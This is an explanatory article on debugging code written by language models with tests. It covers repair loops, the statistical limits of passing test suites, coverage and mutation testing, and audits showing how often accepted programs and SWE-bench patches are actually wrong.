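# Test-based debugging of code written by language models

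## Correctness, test cases and the repair loop

Test-based debugging means running a program on chosen inputs, comparing its outputs with the correct ones, and using any mismatch to find and fix the error. Programmers have always worked this way. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write a great deal of code. Their programs usually look right and often pass the few tests that came with the request, but they can still fail on inputs that nobody tried. To repair them, people or software can look for an input on which the program fails, determine the correct output, and give the failure to the model so that it can revise the code. This loop is then repeated on the revised program.

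### Asking a model for a program

The simplest request is for a single function, a named piece of code that takes some inputs and returns an output. The prompt contains the function's name and parameters (its signature) and a short description in plain English, which Python programmers call a docstring, and the model writes the body. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, this way on 164 hand-written problems they named HumanEval. One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list and gives the example that [5, 8, 7, 1] should produce 12. More recent prompts tend to be more detailed. In *VIBEPASS*, Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) assembled a collection of problems from programming contests. A typical problem there comes with worked examples, starter code and exact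 limits on the size of the list and of the numbers in it.

A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a different program each time. This makes it possible to ask for a new program instead of repairing the old one, which is called resampling. On the odd-numbers problem, a single attempt by Codex passed the tests with probability 0.17.

Comparing a program's text with a reference solution is a poor way to judge whether it is correct, because programs with very different text can compute the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that BLEU, a measure of textual similarity, often scored incorrect programs higher than correct ones, and judged programs by running them instead.

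### Specifications and correctness

A specification is a statement of what a program must do, in words or in logic. It settles which inputs the program has to handle and which output belongs to each. Take this small task:

> Given a list of whole numbers and a limit k of at least 0, return the length of the longest unbroken stretch of the list whose sum is at most k.

An unbroken stretch is a run of consecutive elements, and if no stretch qualifies the answer is 0. The words "of at least 0" restrict the permitted inputs, so a program can be correct whatever it does when k = −1.

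English descriptions are often vague about which inputs a function must accept. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, noted that a docstring may not specify whether a function only has to accept positive integers. They added preconditions to the HumanEval problems. These are lines of code, such as `assert n > 0`, that reject invalid inputs. A validator is a small separate program that does the same job. Bansal and colleagues had a language model write one for each of their problems and discarded any validator that rejected an official test input.

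With the permitted inputs settled, correctness has an exact meaning. Write D for the set of permitted inputs and f(x) for the output that the specification requires on input x. A program P is correct if

P(x) = f(x) for every x in D.

If a specification accepts several outputs for one input, for example "return any one of the longest stretches", P(x) has to be one of them. A failing input, or counterexample, is any x in D on which P crashes or returns something other than f(x). One failing input proves the program wrong, but no single run proves it right, because D in the example contains infinitely many lists.

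Research papers often use "correct" in a weaker sense. Chen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed a set of tests. Bansal and colleagues are more careful and call a solution that passes every official test "silver", because those tests may be incomplete.

A second distinction, from *SWEBOK v4*, a standard guide to software engineering, is between a failure, which is the wrong behaviour somebody observes, and a fault, which is the mistake in the code that causes it. Testing reveals failures, but the repair has to remove the fault. No general method can trace a failure to its fault with certainty, and several different changes to the code may make the same failure go away.

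### An example program and its tests

Most programmers and most models would solve the stretch problem with a sliding window. The program extends the window to the right one element at a time, and whenever the sum exceeds k, it drops elements from the left until the sum is at most k.

```python
def longest_stretch(nums, k):
    left = total = best = 0
    for right in range(len(nums)):
        total += nums[right]
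        while total > k:
            total -= nums[left]
            left += 1
        best = max(best, right - left + 1)
    return best
```

On the list [4, 1, 1] with k = 2, the window first takes in the 4, which exceeds the limit, and drops it. It then takes in the two 1s, whose sum of 2 is within the limit, so the program returns 2. The inner loop always stops, because an empty window has sum 0 and k is never negative.

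A test case is one input together with the output the program should give. The definition in *SWEBOK v4* is wider and takes in things like timing and the state of the system, since large software may react differently to the same input on different occasions. The function above has no memory, so input and output are enough. A set of test cases makes a test suite, and a program passes the suite when it gives the right output on all of them. In Python a test case usually takes the form of an assertion, a line that halts with an error if the equality in it does not hold. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, require this form from the model that writes their tests, because software can then pick out the function call and the expected answer automatically. The example comes with three:

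```python
assert longest_stretch([1, 2, 3], 3) == 2
assert longest_stretch([4, 1, 1], 2) == 2
assert longest_stretch([5], 3) == 0
```

The program passes all three tests, but it is wrong. *AdverMCTS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term pseudo-correct for incorrect programs that pass every available test.

The three tests are visible tests, which the model may see while it works. Judging the result also requires hidden tests, which the model never sees. Li and colleagues give their system at most five visible tests per problem and grade its final program on a larger hidden suite.

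Visible tests also fill in the specification. The third test above settles that a list with no qualifying stretch should produce 0 and not, for instance, an error message. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 87 research and supporting records, therefore treats a test in the prompt and a test result returned after a failed attempt as different interventions. In an experiment for *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran the same code-generating tool with and without the tests in its first prompt. The first repair raised the share of completed tasks by 871% on average without the tests, but by less than 5% with them. Later repairs made little difference in either version. Much of the first repair's gain without the tests probably came from test results supplying missing information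 about the task, not from debugging.

Ordinary tests tend to miss corner cases, which are permitted but unusual inputs such as an empty list or a limit of exactly 0. Bansal and colleagues classified the mistakes in a collection of wrong programs written by language models, each of which passed between 10% and 90% of its official tests. Of these programs, 32% overlooked an unusual input, 28% contained a wrong condition, 27% were off by one, and only 8% used the wrong algorithm. Most had the right idea but got a detail wrong, though the selection favoured subtle mistakes and excluded programs that crashed.

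### The loop

Many coding tools already contain a simple repair loop. As Kiecker and colleagues describe it, the model generates a program, the tool compiles it or runs the tests, and any errors go back to the model for a repair, until the program passes or the tool reaches a fixed number of attempts. Given the sliding-window program, such a loop would stop at once, with three tests passed and the fault still in place. A loop that is meant to catch pseudo-correct programs has to go looking for trouble:

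1. Generate. Give the model the specification and the visible tests, and have it write a program.
2. Run the tests. Do this in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do no damage. If a test fails, go straight to step 5.
3. Search for a failing input. Try permitted inputs that the existing tests do not cover.
4. Decide the correct output for each promising input. If the program's output differs, the input and the correct output form a new test case.
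5. Return the failure to the model. The prompt now contains the program, the input, the output it gave and the output it should have given, and the model writes a revised program.
6. Re-run everything, old tests and new, because a repair can break something that worked before.
7. Stop or repeat. Stop when the search finds no further failure or the budget runs out; otherwise go back to step 3, or to step 5 if a test still fails.

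Steps 3 and 4 are hard to separate because nobody can tell that an input is a failing input without knowing, or at least suspecting, what the right output is. The oracle is whatever decides the right output. It can be a person, a trusted program or a precise specification, and *SWEBOK v4* allows for oracles that sometimes reach no verdict. Bansal and colleagues have an easy oracle because each of their problems comes with an accepted human solution. They count a test as fault-triggering when the input is valid, the faulty program gets it wrong and the accepted solution gets it right. Someone with a new task usually has no accepted solution to consult.

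As for the budget in step 7, Kiecker and colleagues measured how much each extra repair round helps. They ran four existing tools and a simple chat-style baseline on writing programs, writing tests and translating code, with up to ten repairs. Most of the gain came in the first three or four repairs, and there was almost none after five to seven. They used three low-cost models and did not repeat every run, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. They suspect that stronger models need fewer rounds. Their loops also used only the errors from the tools' own checks. A loop that keeps finding new failing inputs gives the model new errors to fix, so it might keep improving for longer.

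### Four uses of a failure

Step 5 sends the failure back for repair. A failure can also be used to discard candidate programs, guide a search, or train a model.

The most direct way to use test results is to prompt the model to repair its code. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) describes an early version, in which a model with no further training receives the results of running its program on unit tests (tests of a single function or other small part) and tries again. Test feedback helped consistently. When no tests were available, the model could still improve somewhat by explaining its code line by line, as programmers sometimes explain a bug to a rubber duck.

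Instead of repairing a program, a system can generate many, run the tests on each, and keep one that passes. Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The second figure is generous because it counts a problem as solved if any of the hundred programs passes the tests used for grading, even if that program is wrong in ways the tests miss. The filter is only as good as its tests, and each newly found failure improves it. *ATGen* (2025) trained a model to write tests that expose bugs, and found that these tests made a more effective filter.

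Test failures can also guide a search while it is running. The system of Li and colleagues builds a tree of partial lines of reasoning, and the model writes a complete program from each new branch. Programs that pass the visible tests go into a pool. A second process, the attacker, looks for inputs on which these programs disagree. A language model then reads the problem and the conflicting outputs, and either picks the output it judges correct or discards the input as ambiguous. The search penalizes the branch behind each program that gave a wrong output, and so spends less time there. All later programs must also pass the new test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker cannot detect an error if every program in the pool gives the same wrong output.

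Training a model on failures changes the programs it later writes for other problems. Wang and colleagues train two models against each other. One writes programs and earns reward for passing tests, while the other reads those programs, writes tests for them and earns reward when the programs fail. For each problem, the system keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed, and deletes a test once the current programs pass it. If the book has tests for a problem, a new program's reward is the average of its pass rates on those tests and on the new ones, which discourages the model from reintroducing old bugs. Versions of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder trained this way matched or beat versions trained with human-annotated tests.

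A wrong expected output would cause correct programs to fail. Wang and colleagues avoid this by running every new test against a known solution and correcting any expected output the test-writing model got wrong. They have a known solution because the problem came from a dataset. Liang and colleagues caution against assuming that one will be available in ordinary use, since a model may have learned from reference solutions in training and still have none to check against when someone brings it a new task.

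## What a passing test suite shows

A program that passes its tests gives the right output on those inputs. Any wider claim, such as that it will rarely fail in use, needs an assumption about where the tests came from or what kind of program it is.

### Why tests cannot show the absence of bugs

Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He drew this conclusion from an argument about hardware. His university had a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, would take more than 10,000 years at some tens of microseconds each. Testers can therefore try only a sample, which may miss whole classes of "critical" multiplications. Users still need every product to be right, because nobody knows in advance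 which few the machine will have to compute.

Faster computers do not solve the problem. A machine that checked a billion multiplications a second would finish Dijkstra's circuit in about seven months. Two 64-bit numbers, a common size today, have 2^128 combinations, and checking them all would take the same machine about 10^22 years.

There is also a logical reason that passing tests doesn't prove a program correct. Suppose a program passes n tests, and x is a permitted input that none of them uses. A second program that returns a wrong answer on x but otherwise behaves identically would pass the same n tests. We therefore can't tell the two programs apart from the test results, however large n is.

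This argument assumes that the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Dijkstra himself concluded that a convincing case for correctness has to use the program's internal structure. In a shorter paper, *Structured programming*, he wrote that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program text, which is roughly how today's program verifiers work.

### From passed tests to a failure rate

Tests can still show that failures are probably rare. Let p be the share of inputs, drawn at random from real use, on which the program fails. One random test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability

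(1 − p)^n.

The largest failure rate p still compatible with n passes is the one at which the probability of n passes, (1 − p)^n, equals 5%. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n passes, a tester can rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence.

With 300 passes, the bound on the failure rate is 1%, since a program that fails on 1% of inputs passes 300 random tests only 4.9% of the time. Three passes, as in the stretch example, rule out only failure rates above 63%. That figure comes from the exact formula because the approximation is poor for so few tests. A corner case that occurs once in a million inputs needs about three million random tests to be caught with 95% probability. A program whose only fault is that corner case passes 300 random tests with probability 99.97%.

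Software can have a failure rate even though code does not wear out. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program is simply right or wrong, but its failures look random because its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. They considered a control system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. At ten inputs a second, the probability of failure on each input has to be below about 3 × 10^−15. Testing one copy at normal speed would take more than a million years on average to produce a single failure.

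The 95% means that a program worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing every test, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It does not mean that a program that passes is 95% likely to be good, because that probability also depends on what sort of programs the model tends to write. Suppose that 20% of its programs for some task are correct and that each of the others fails on 1% of inputs. By Bayes' theorem, a program that passes 300 random tests is 84% likely to be correct. If the wrong programs fail on only 0.1% of inputs, the same 300 passes raise the probability from 20% to just 25%.

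### What hand-picked tests change

The 3/n bound requires tests drawn independently from the operational profile, the mix of inputs the program will receive in use. A suite written by a person or a model is not sampled this way, because it contains the inputs that came to the writer's mind. If the same oversight affects both the program and its tests, the tests will not reveal it, however many pass.

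Language models test some kinds of input much more often than others. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models write tests for 895 complex Java functions. Where each kind of input was relevant, the tests that ran successfully included a null input (a missing value) in 34.8% of cases, an empty input in 38.8% and a negative input in 23.8%. The figure was more than 93% for true/false values, where the possibilities are obvious.

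Hand-picked tests can be much better than random ones at finding bugs. Someone who suspects that the code fails when the input is exactly 10 can test that input, while random sampling might take thousands of draws to reach it. But hand-picked tests don't provide an estimate of p.

Random tests can also violate the independence assumption, because failing inputs often arrive in clusters. Salako and Zhao model this with λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another. If a program fails on 1% of inputs and λ = 0.9, its failures come in runs of ten on average. By their formula, it passes 300 consecutive tests 73% of the time, compared with 5% if the tests were independent, so a tester who ignored the clustering would be far too confident in the program.

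After a repair, the earlier test results belong to a different version of the program. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix made no difference than to discard the record and count passes from zero. Any test that the model saw while repairing the program is also no longer a random draw.

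The expected outputs may themselves be wrong, particularly if a model wrote them. *CVeDRL* (2026) calculates when a pass still makes a program more likely to be correct. Let v be the probability that a test's expected output is right, and r the probability that a test with the right output exposes a given wrong program. A correct program passes with probability v and a wrong one with probability 1 − vr, so a pass raises the odds of correctness only if v is greater than 1/(1 + r). If r is 50%, more than two thirds of the expected outputs have to be right. If r is 10%, more than about 91% do.

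Fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, offers another way to measure the remaining risk. *STADS* (2018) proposes estimating U, the probability that the next input does something new, such as following an unseen path through the code. One estimator, Good-Turing, divides the number of paths seen exactly once by the number of inputs, so five such paths in a million inputs give a U of five in a million. *STADS* presents 1 − U as the likelihood that bugs are absent, in direct reply to Dijkstra. That seems too strong, because U concerns the next generated input, not every permitted one, and a fault can be on a path that earlier inputs followed without triggering it.

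### Choosing among many programs

Coding systems often generate many programs and keep one that passes the tests. Passing the suite is then weaker evidence that the program is correct than it would be if only one program had been tested.

Suppose that 20% of a model's programs for a task are correct, 10% are wrong but pass the tests, and 70% fail. Then 30% of the programs pass, and a third of those are wrong. If a better test suite reduces the wrong programs that pass from 10% to 2% of the total, then 22% pass, and about 9% of those are wrong.

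Generating more programs does not change these proportions. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let a be the share of programs that are correct and accepted, and s the share accepted for any reason. If a system generates N programs and submits a random one of those accepted, the submission is correct with probability

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor is the chance that the tests accept anything at all, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor, a/s, is a ceiling. For the two suites above, the formula gives:

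| Programs generated | Submission correct, 10% wrong but passing | Submission correct, 2% wrong but passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 55% | 65% |
| 10 | 65% | 83% |
| 100 | 67% | 91% |

After ten programs the weaker suite has nearly reached its ceiling, and ninety more add two points.

How often a passing program is correct also depends on the difficulty of the task. On an easy task, 60% of programs might be correct and 5% wrong but passing, so about 8% of the passing programs are wrong. On a hard task where only 1% are correct and 5% are wrong but passing, five out of six passing programs are wrong. This happens even though the tests pass a smaller share of the wrong programs on the hard task (about 5%) than on the easy one (12.5%). The hard task also takes about 17 attempts on average to produce a passing program, so needing many attempts is a reason to trust a pass less.

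*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern in practice. Weaker models produced wrong but passing programs at higher rates, and some could not match a single attempt by a stronger model no matter how many programs they generated. With a penalty for accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it can be zero if the penalty exceeds the reward for a correct program. A repair loop that stops at the first pass selects programs in the same way, because it also keeps whatever passes the tests.

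### What coverage measures

Programmers often judge a test suite by its coverage, which is how much of the program it runs. Line coverage is the share of lines that at least one test executes. Branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes at decision points that occur during the tests, so an `if` is fully covered only when the tests make its condition true at least once and false at least once.

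Consider a shop that takes 10% off orders of 10 or more items, with prices in whole cents:

```python
def order_total(quantity, unit_price):
    total = quantity * unit_price
    if quantity > 10:
        total = total - total // 10
    return total
```

Suppose a function uses `>` where it should use `>=`. Two tests, one with 5 items and one with 20, run every line and take both branches of the `if`, so line and branch coverage are both 100%. Both tests pass despite the bug because neither uses the boundary value.

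A fault produces a visible failure only if the faulty line runs, the program's state becomes wrong as a result, and the wrong state affects the output. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, call these conditions execution, infection and propagation. In the shop example, every input executes the faulty line, but only a quantity of 10 infects the state, because `>` and `>=` agree for any other number. The error then propagates unless the price is 0, since a free item costs nothing with or without the discount. A test with 10 free items would run the faulty line, take the wrong branch and still pass.

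Line coverage measures only whether each line runs. Branch coverage also requires each branch to be taken both ways, but inputs on which the fault has no effect can still achieve that. In the sliding-window program, for example, the first of the three tests runs every line and takes every branch both ways on its own. Coverage also doesn't detect missing code. If the model had left out the discount altogether, a single test would reach 100%. Tests add to coverage even if they check nothing, and Shi and colleagues point out that a test with a wrong expected output does too.

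### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures whether a suite detects faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as `>` turned into `>=` or a plus into a minus. It then runs the suite on each copy. If a test fails, the suite has "killed" that mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. To kill a mutant, a test has to execute the changed code, the change has to alter the program's state in a way that affects the output, and the test has to check that output.

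The tests with 5 and 20 items do not kill the mutant that replaces `>` with `>=`. Here the mutant is the correct program, although the score does not show this. Its survival does show that no test distinguishes the two versions, and comparing them shows that they differ for an order of 10 items. Deciding what that order should cost still requires the specification.

Mutation testing is also limited because the faults it plants are small edits. A model that misreads a task may write a program that is wrong in a way no small edit resembles.

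### How well these scores predict bug detection

Older studies disagree about how well coverage predicts fault detection, as *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) recounts. Wong and colleagues found that coverage tracked fault detection better than suite size did, while Namin and Andrews found that both mattered. A larger suite tends to cover more code and catch more bugs, so coverage and the number of bugs caught can rise together even if coverage does nothing to help catch them. Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites of equal size and found that coverage was not strongly correlated with effectiveness. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites their result alongside evidence that killing mutants correlates with catching real faults. However, Papadakis and colleagues found that much of this correlation also disappears when size is held fixed.

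Most of that work used tests written by people. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated it with 101,123 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods. Each method came from an open-source project and had a known bug and a known fix, so the models could write tests from either version. When they worked from the fixed code, coverage and mutation score were informative for comparing one model's tests with another's, and suite size made little difference. When they worked from the buggy code and the aim was to expose the bug, coverage was unreliable. Mutation testing did not apply, because it needs tests that pass on the original program, which here was the buggy code, and tests that reveal the bug fail on that code.

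A debugging loop is in the second situation because it tests code that may be wrong. High coverage is therefore weak evidence, but gaps in coverage still show which code no test has run.

Coverage also gives little basis for comparing test suites when nearly all of them score close to the maximum. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports line coverage clustered near 100% while mutation scores varied widely. Mutation score correlated only weakly with line coverage (0.11) and branch coverage (0.10). Suites with more tests had somewhat lower mutation scores (a correlation of −0.31), so a larger suite is not necessarily better at detecting faults.

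### When a finite number of tests is enough

Dijkstra's remark does not apply when the tests cover every permitted input. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* makes this point about functions with finitely many inputs. If the shop sells at most 500 items per order at prices up to 10,000 cents, `order_total` has about five million permitted inputs, and a computer can run them all in seconds. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion, which is also manageable if each run is fast. Passing all of these tests proves the function correct, provided that the expected outputs are right and the function depends only on its input. In practice, finding the expected outputs is harder than running the tests, because five million are too many to work out by hand.

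Tests can also show that a program is correct on infinitely many inputs if something is known about the program's form. Suppose a reader of the code can see that it charges the correct full price below some threshold and applies the correct discount from that threshold up. If the program passes a test that expects full price for 9 items and another that expects the discount for 10, the threshold must be 10, and the program is correct for every order size.

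If a program and its specification both compute polynomials of degree at most d, agreement at d + 1 different points proves that they agree everywhere. This is because their difference is also a polynomial of degree at most d, which has at most d zeros unless it is zero everywhere. Three tests are therefore enough to check a program known to compute ax² + bx + c, for any a, b and c, against a specification of the same form. The proof fails if the code might contain a special case such as "if x is 1000, return 0".

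A known list of possible mistakes similarly limits the number of tests needed. In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) made a table for each of a large set of contest problems, with a row for every wrong submission, a column for every test, and a 1 wherever the submission failed. The table's rank, r, is the smallest number of columns from which all the others can be built as weighted sums. The r tests in those columns catch every wrong program the full suite catches, because a program with zeros in those columns has zeros in all of them. This guarantee covers only mistakes already in the table. Finding good tests without the table was much harder, and the best test-writing method they tried caught about 60% of a varied selection of the wrong programs.

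How much it helps to know a program's form depends on more than the number of programs that form allows. *Skeleton Coding* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2026) studies "skeletons", outlines that fix a program's data types and functions but not the code inside them. It proves that, for any d, there is a task with two skeletons that each allow 2^d different programs, where identifying the right program takes 2^d − 1 tests with one skeleton and only d with the other. Each test eliminates at most one wrong program with the first skeleton, but half of the remaining programs with the second. For d = 10, the first skeleton needs 1,023 tests and the second needs 10. Ten tests with the first skeleton would leave about a one in a thousand chance of choosing the right program.

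Testing the parts separately can make just as large a difference. Golatkar and colleagues consider a chain of n steps, each of which reads one input bit and one bit from the step before. Each step has only four possible inputs, so 4n tests check all of them completely. Testing only the chain's final output can take 2^n tests, because later steps may hide an earlier error on all but one input. With 20 steps, that is 80 tests compared with about a million.

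These examples are constructed extremes, but the difficulty behind them is common in practice. The model usually chooses the program's structure, so the person writing the tests does not know how many will be enough. Golatkar and colleagues gave coding agents increasing fractions of a test suite and graded the resulting programs on the hidden full suite. Error rates fell as the agents received more tests, but on average no number of tests produced a program that passed the full suite.

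## How often code that passes its tests is wrong

To audit a test suite, researchers take programs that passed it, run them against stronger tests and count how many fail. Published audits have found that from about 1% to more than 80% of the programs that passed are wrong. The share depends on the original tests, on the model that wrote the programs and on how thoroughly the auditors searched. Nearly all the auditors got the correct outputs from a human-written solution.

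### Short functions and contest problems

The HumanEval benchmark has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. In 2023 Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus, which has about 80 times as many. To make the new tests, a language model read the reference solution and wrote some starting inputs. Software then varied these according to their type, for example by removing or repeating a random item in a list, and ran the reference solution on each input to get the expected output. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that pass rates fell by 15% with the added tests.

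Later benchmarks also used many generated inputs and a reference solution, including LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Ma and colleagues took language-model solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's hidden tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a practice site with its own tests. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of the solutions to hard ones.

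Adding more inputs of the same kind eventually stops helping because the tests overlap in what they catch. Suppose each test exposes a given wrong program with probability p, and the results of different tests have an average correlation of ρ. Then n tests are worth only about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However large n becomes, this number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so the chance of catching the program levels off near 1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ). With p = 20% and ρ = 0.1, the whole suite is worth at most ten independent tests, and the ceiling is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Fifty independent tests would catch the same program more than 99.99% of the time.

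The formula is approximate, but it fits what Ma and colleagues observed on TCGBench, their set of 1,840 contest problems with an average of 37 wrong human submissions each. On problems from the contest site AtCoder, 100 random inputs exposed 83% of the wrong submissions, but they exposed every known wrong submission on only 22% of the problems. Ma and colleagues then had a model study correct solutions, compare failed submissions with their corrected versions, and write programs that generate inputs aimed at the mistakes it found. Fifty of these inputs exposed about 94% of the wrong submissions, and every known wrong submission on 41% of the problems.

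*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often test suites accept wrong programs and how often they reject correct ones. The researchers had three models write programs for 1,253 contest problems and used the contests' official tests to get the true verdicts. They then compared those verdicts with the results of tests from two existing datasets, TACO and CodeContests, and from their own, HardTests. The table gives averages over four levels of difficulty for the weakest and the strongest of the three models.

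| Programs by | Tests from | Share of accepted programs that are wrong | Share of correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | TACO | 39% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CodeContests | 48% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HardTests | 21% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | TACO | 12% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | CodeContests | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | HardTests | 7% | 4% |

As in the earlier calculations, code that passes its tests is more likely to be wrong when the model is weaker or the task is harder. On the hardest problems, 82% of the small model's programs that passed TACO's tests were wrong.

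Many of the wrong programs gave right answers too slowly. Among incorrect programs, 30% of those written by models exceeded the contest problem's time limit, compared with 15% of those written by humans. He, Choi and colleagues give the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks each path separately. This is fast on randomly generated trees because they are shallow. If the tree is a single long chain, the paths get longer as the tree grows, so the running time grows with the square of the tree's size. Random tests will almost never include a chain.

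HardTests therefore includes inputs designed to expose particular mistakes. A model describes flawed solutions to the problem and the situations in which they would fail, then writes a program that generates inputs that create those situations. When the small model's programs were tested only on inputs that a model had written out directly, 58% of those accepted were wrong. Adding randomly generated inputs reduced the figure to 35%, and adding the targeted ones reduced it to 21%.

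Such errors persist in CodeContests+, a later dataset. *CodeHacker* (2026) compared the verdicts of its tests with the true labels and found about 6,000 submissions on which they differed.

### Patches to real software

SWE-bench (2023) tests models on 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a system an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) and the project's code from before the fix. The system has to write a patch, a set of edits to the code. The benchmark then runs tests that come from the developers who fixed the issue and that the system never saw. At least one of them fails on the old code and should pass on the patched code, and others check that existing features still work. OpenAI later hired 93 developers to screen out tasks with vague descriptions or unsuitable tests, and published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

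Some wrong patches passed because the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, also ran each project's other tests on 877 accepted patches from three tools, and 7.8% of the patches failed. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found that when a test result ran over two lines in the log, the software that reads the log could mistake a comment such as "Regression for #9362" for the name of a test. Correcting this changed the recorded list of tests for 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches.

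Both teams also looked for mistakes that no existing test would catch by having a language model write new tests and running them on the human fix and the system's patch. UTBoost uses GPT-4o to find where new tests belong in a project's test files and to write them, then flags any patch that behaves differently from the human fix. Two of the researchers then reviewed each case. One task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The original test removed values from both columns in the same rows, so a patch that crashed when only one column had a gap passed it. UTBoost found 26 tasks with inadequate tests. Of the 584 patches that systems had submitted for those tasks and that had passed the original tests, 92 (15.7%) were wrong.

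Wang, Pradel and Liu built PatchDiff, a tool that asks a model to write tests that pass with one of two patches and fail with the other. It runs each test 20 times with both patches and discards tests with inconsistent results. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the accepted patches.

A difference is not necessarily a mistake, so they inspected a sample of 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51 because the issue did not specify the behaviour in question. For example, one issue described a crash when saving a figure to a file, but not whether the figure should keep its link to the window that displayed it. The model's patch dropped the link, while the human fix kept it available after reloading.

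Counting only the patches that are certainly wrong, Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that 11.0% of accepted patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' scores by about six percentage points. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. The gap exists because the issue descriptions are vague, which better tests alone cannot fix.

### Tests aimed at plausible mistakes

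In *SWE-ABS* (ICML 2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues present a two-stage method for systematically strengthening the tests of SWE-bench Verified. They observe that developers write tests to check one particular fix, not to reject every wrong alternative. Both stages rely on the human-written fix to determine correct behaviour.

The first stage looks for code near the patch that the tests don't run. A model (GPT-5 in the main experiment) reads the issue, the human fix and the original tests, and writes additional tests. The system then finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. If the tests miss any of those lines, the model writes more tests to reach them.

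The second stage applies the idea of mutation testing, but with realistic mistakes instead of small mechanical edits. The model writes up to two patches per task that are subtly wrong but still pass the original tests. A majority vote of three model judgments determines whether each patch is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the human fix. In a check of 100 such patches, the vote matched a human's judgment on behaviour 98% of the time. If a wrong patch passes the first-stage tests, the model writes a new test that the human fix passes and the wrong patch fails. In one task, a file reader had to accept the marker "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. A deliberately wrong patch accepted only "NO" and "no", the only two versions the tests tried.

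A task from Django, a framework for building websites, shows the kind of mistake the stronger tests catch. The issue was a request to use an environment variable when Django passes a database password to another program. Environment variables can hold only text, so the human fix converts the password to text first. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed. The new test uses a number as the password, and all 25 fail. Calling them wrong assumes that Django has to accept numeric passwords. The human fix suggests that it does, but the issue, as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarize it, does not mention them.

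The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-scoring systems on the public leaderboard at the end of 2025. For 251 of the 500 tasks, at least one accepted patch failed. Scores fell by 14.6 points on average. The leading system fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place, while the second-placed system fell from 77.4% to 65.4% and took the lead. The old tests had therefore inflated some systems' scores more than others.

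Most of the improvement came from the model's initial tests and from the deliberately wrong patches. The initial tests exposed wrong patches on 190 tasks. Filling the gaps in coverage raised this only to 198, and adding the second stage, which uses the deliberately wrong patches, raised it to 251. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that coverage is a weak guide when the code may be faulty.

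Yu, Cao and colleagues also classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand. In 47 the logic was wrong, and 35 fixed only part of the problem. Only one had an off-by-one error, compared with 27% of the wrong contest programs that Bansal and colleagues examined. One typical logic error involved Django's "Save as new" button, which should have appeared for anyone with permission to add records. The patch showed it only to users who could both add and change records, and no original test tried a user who could add records but not change them.

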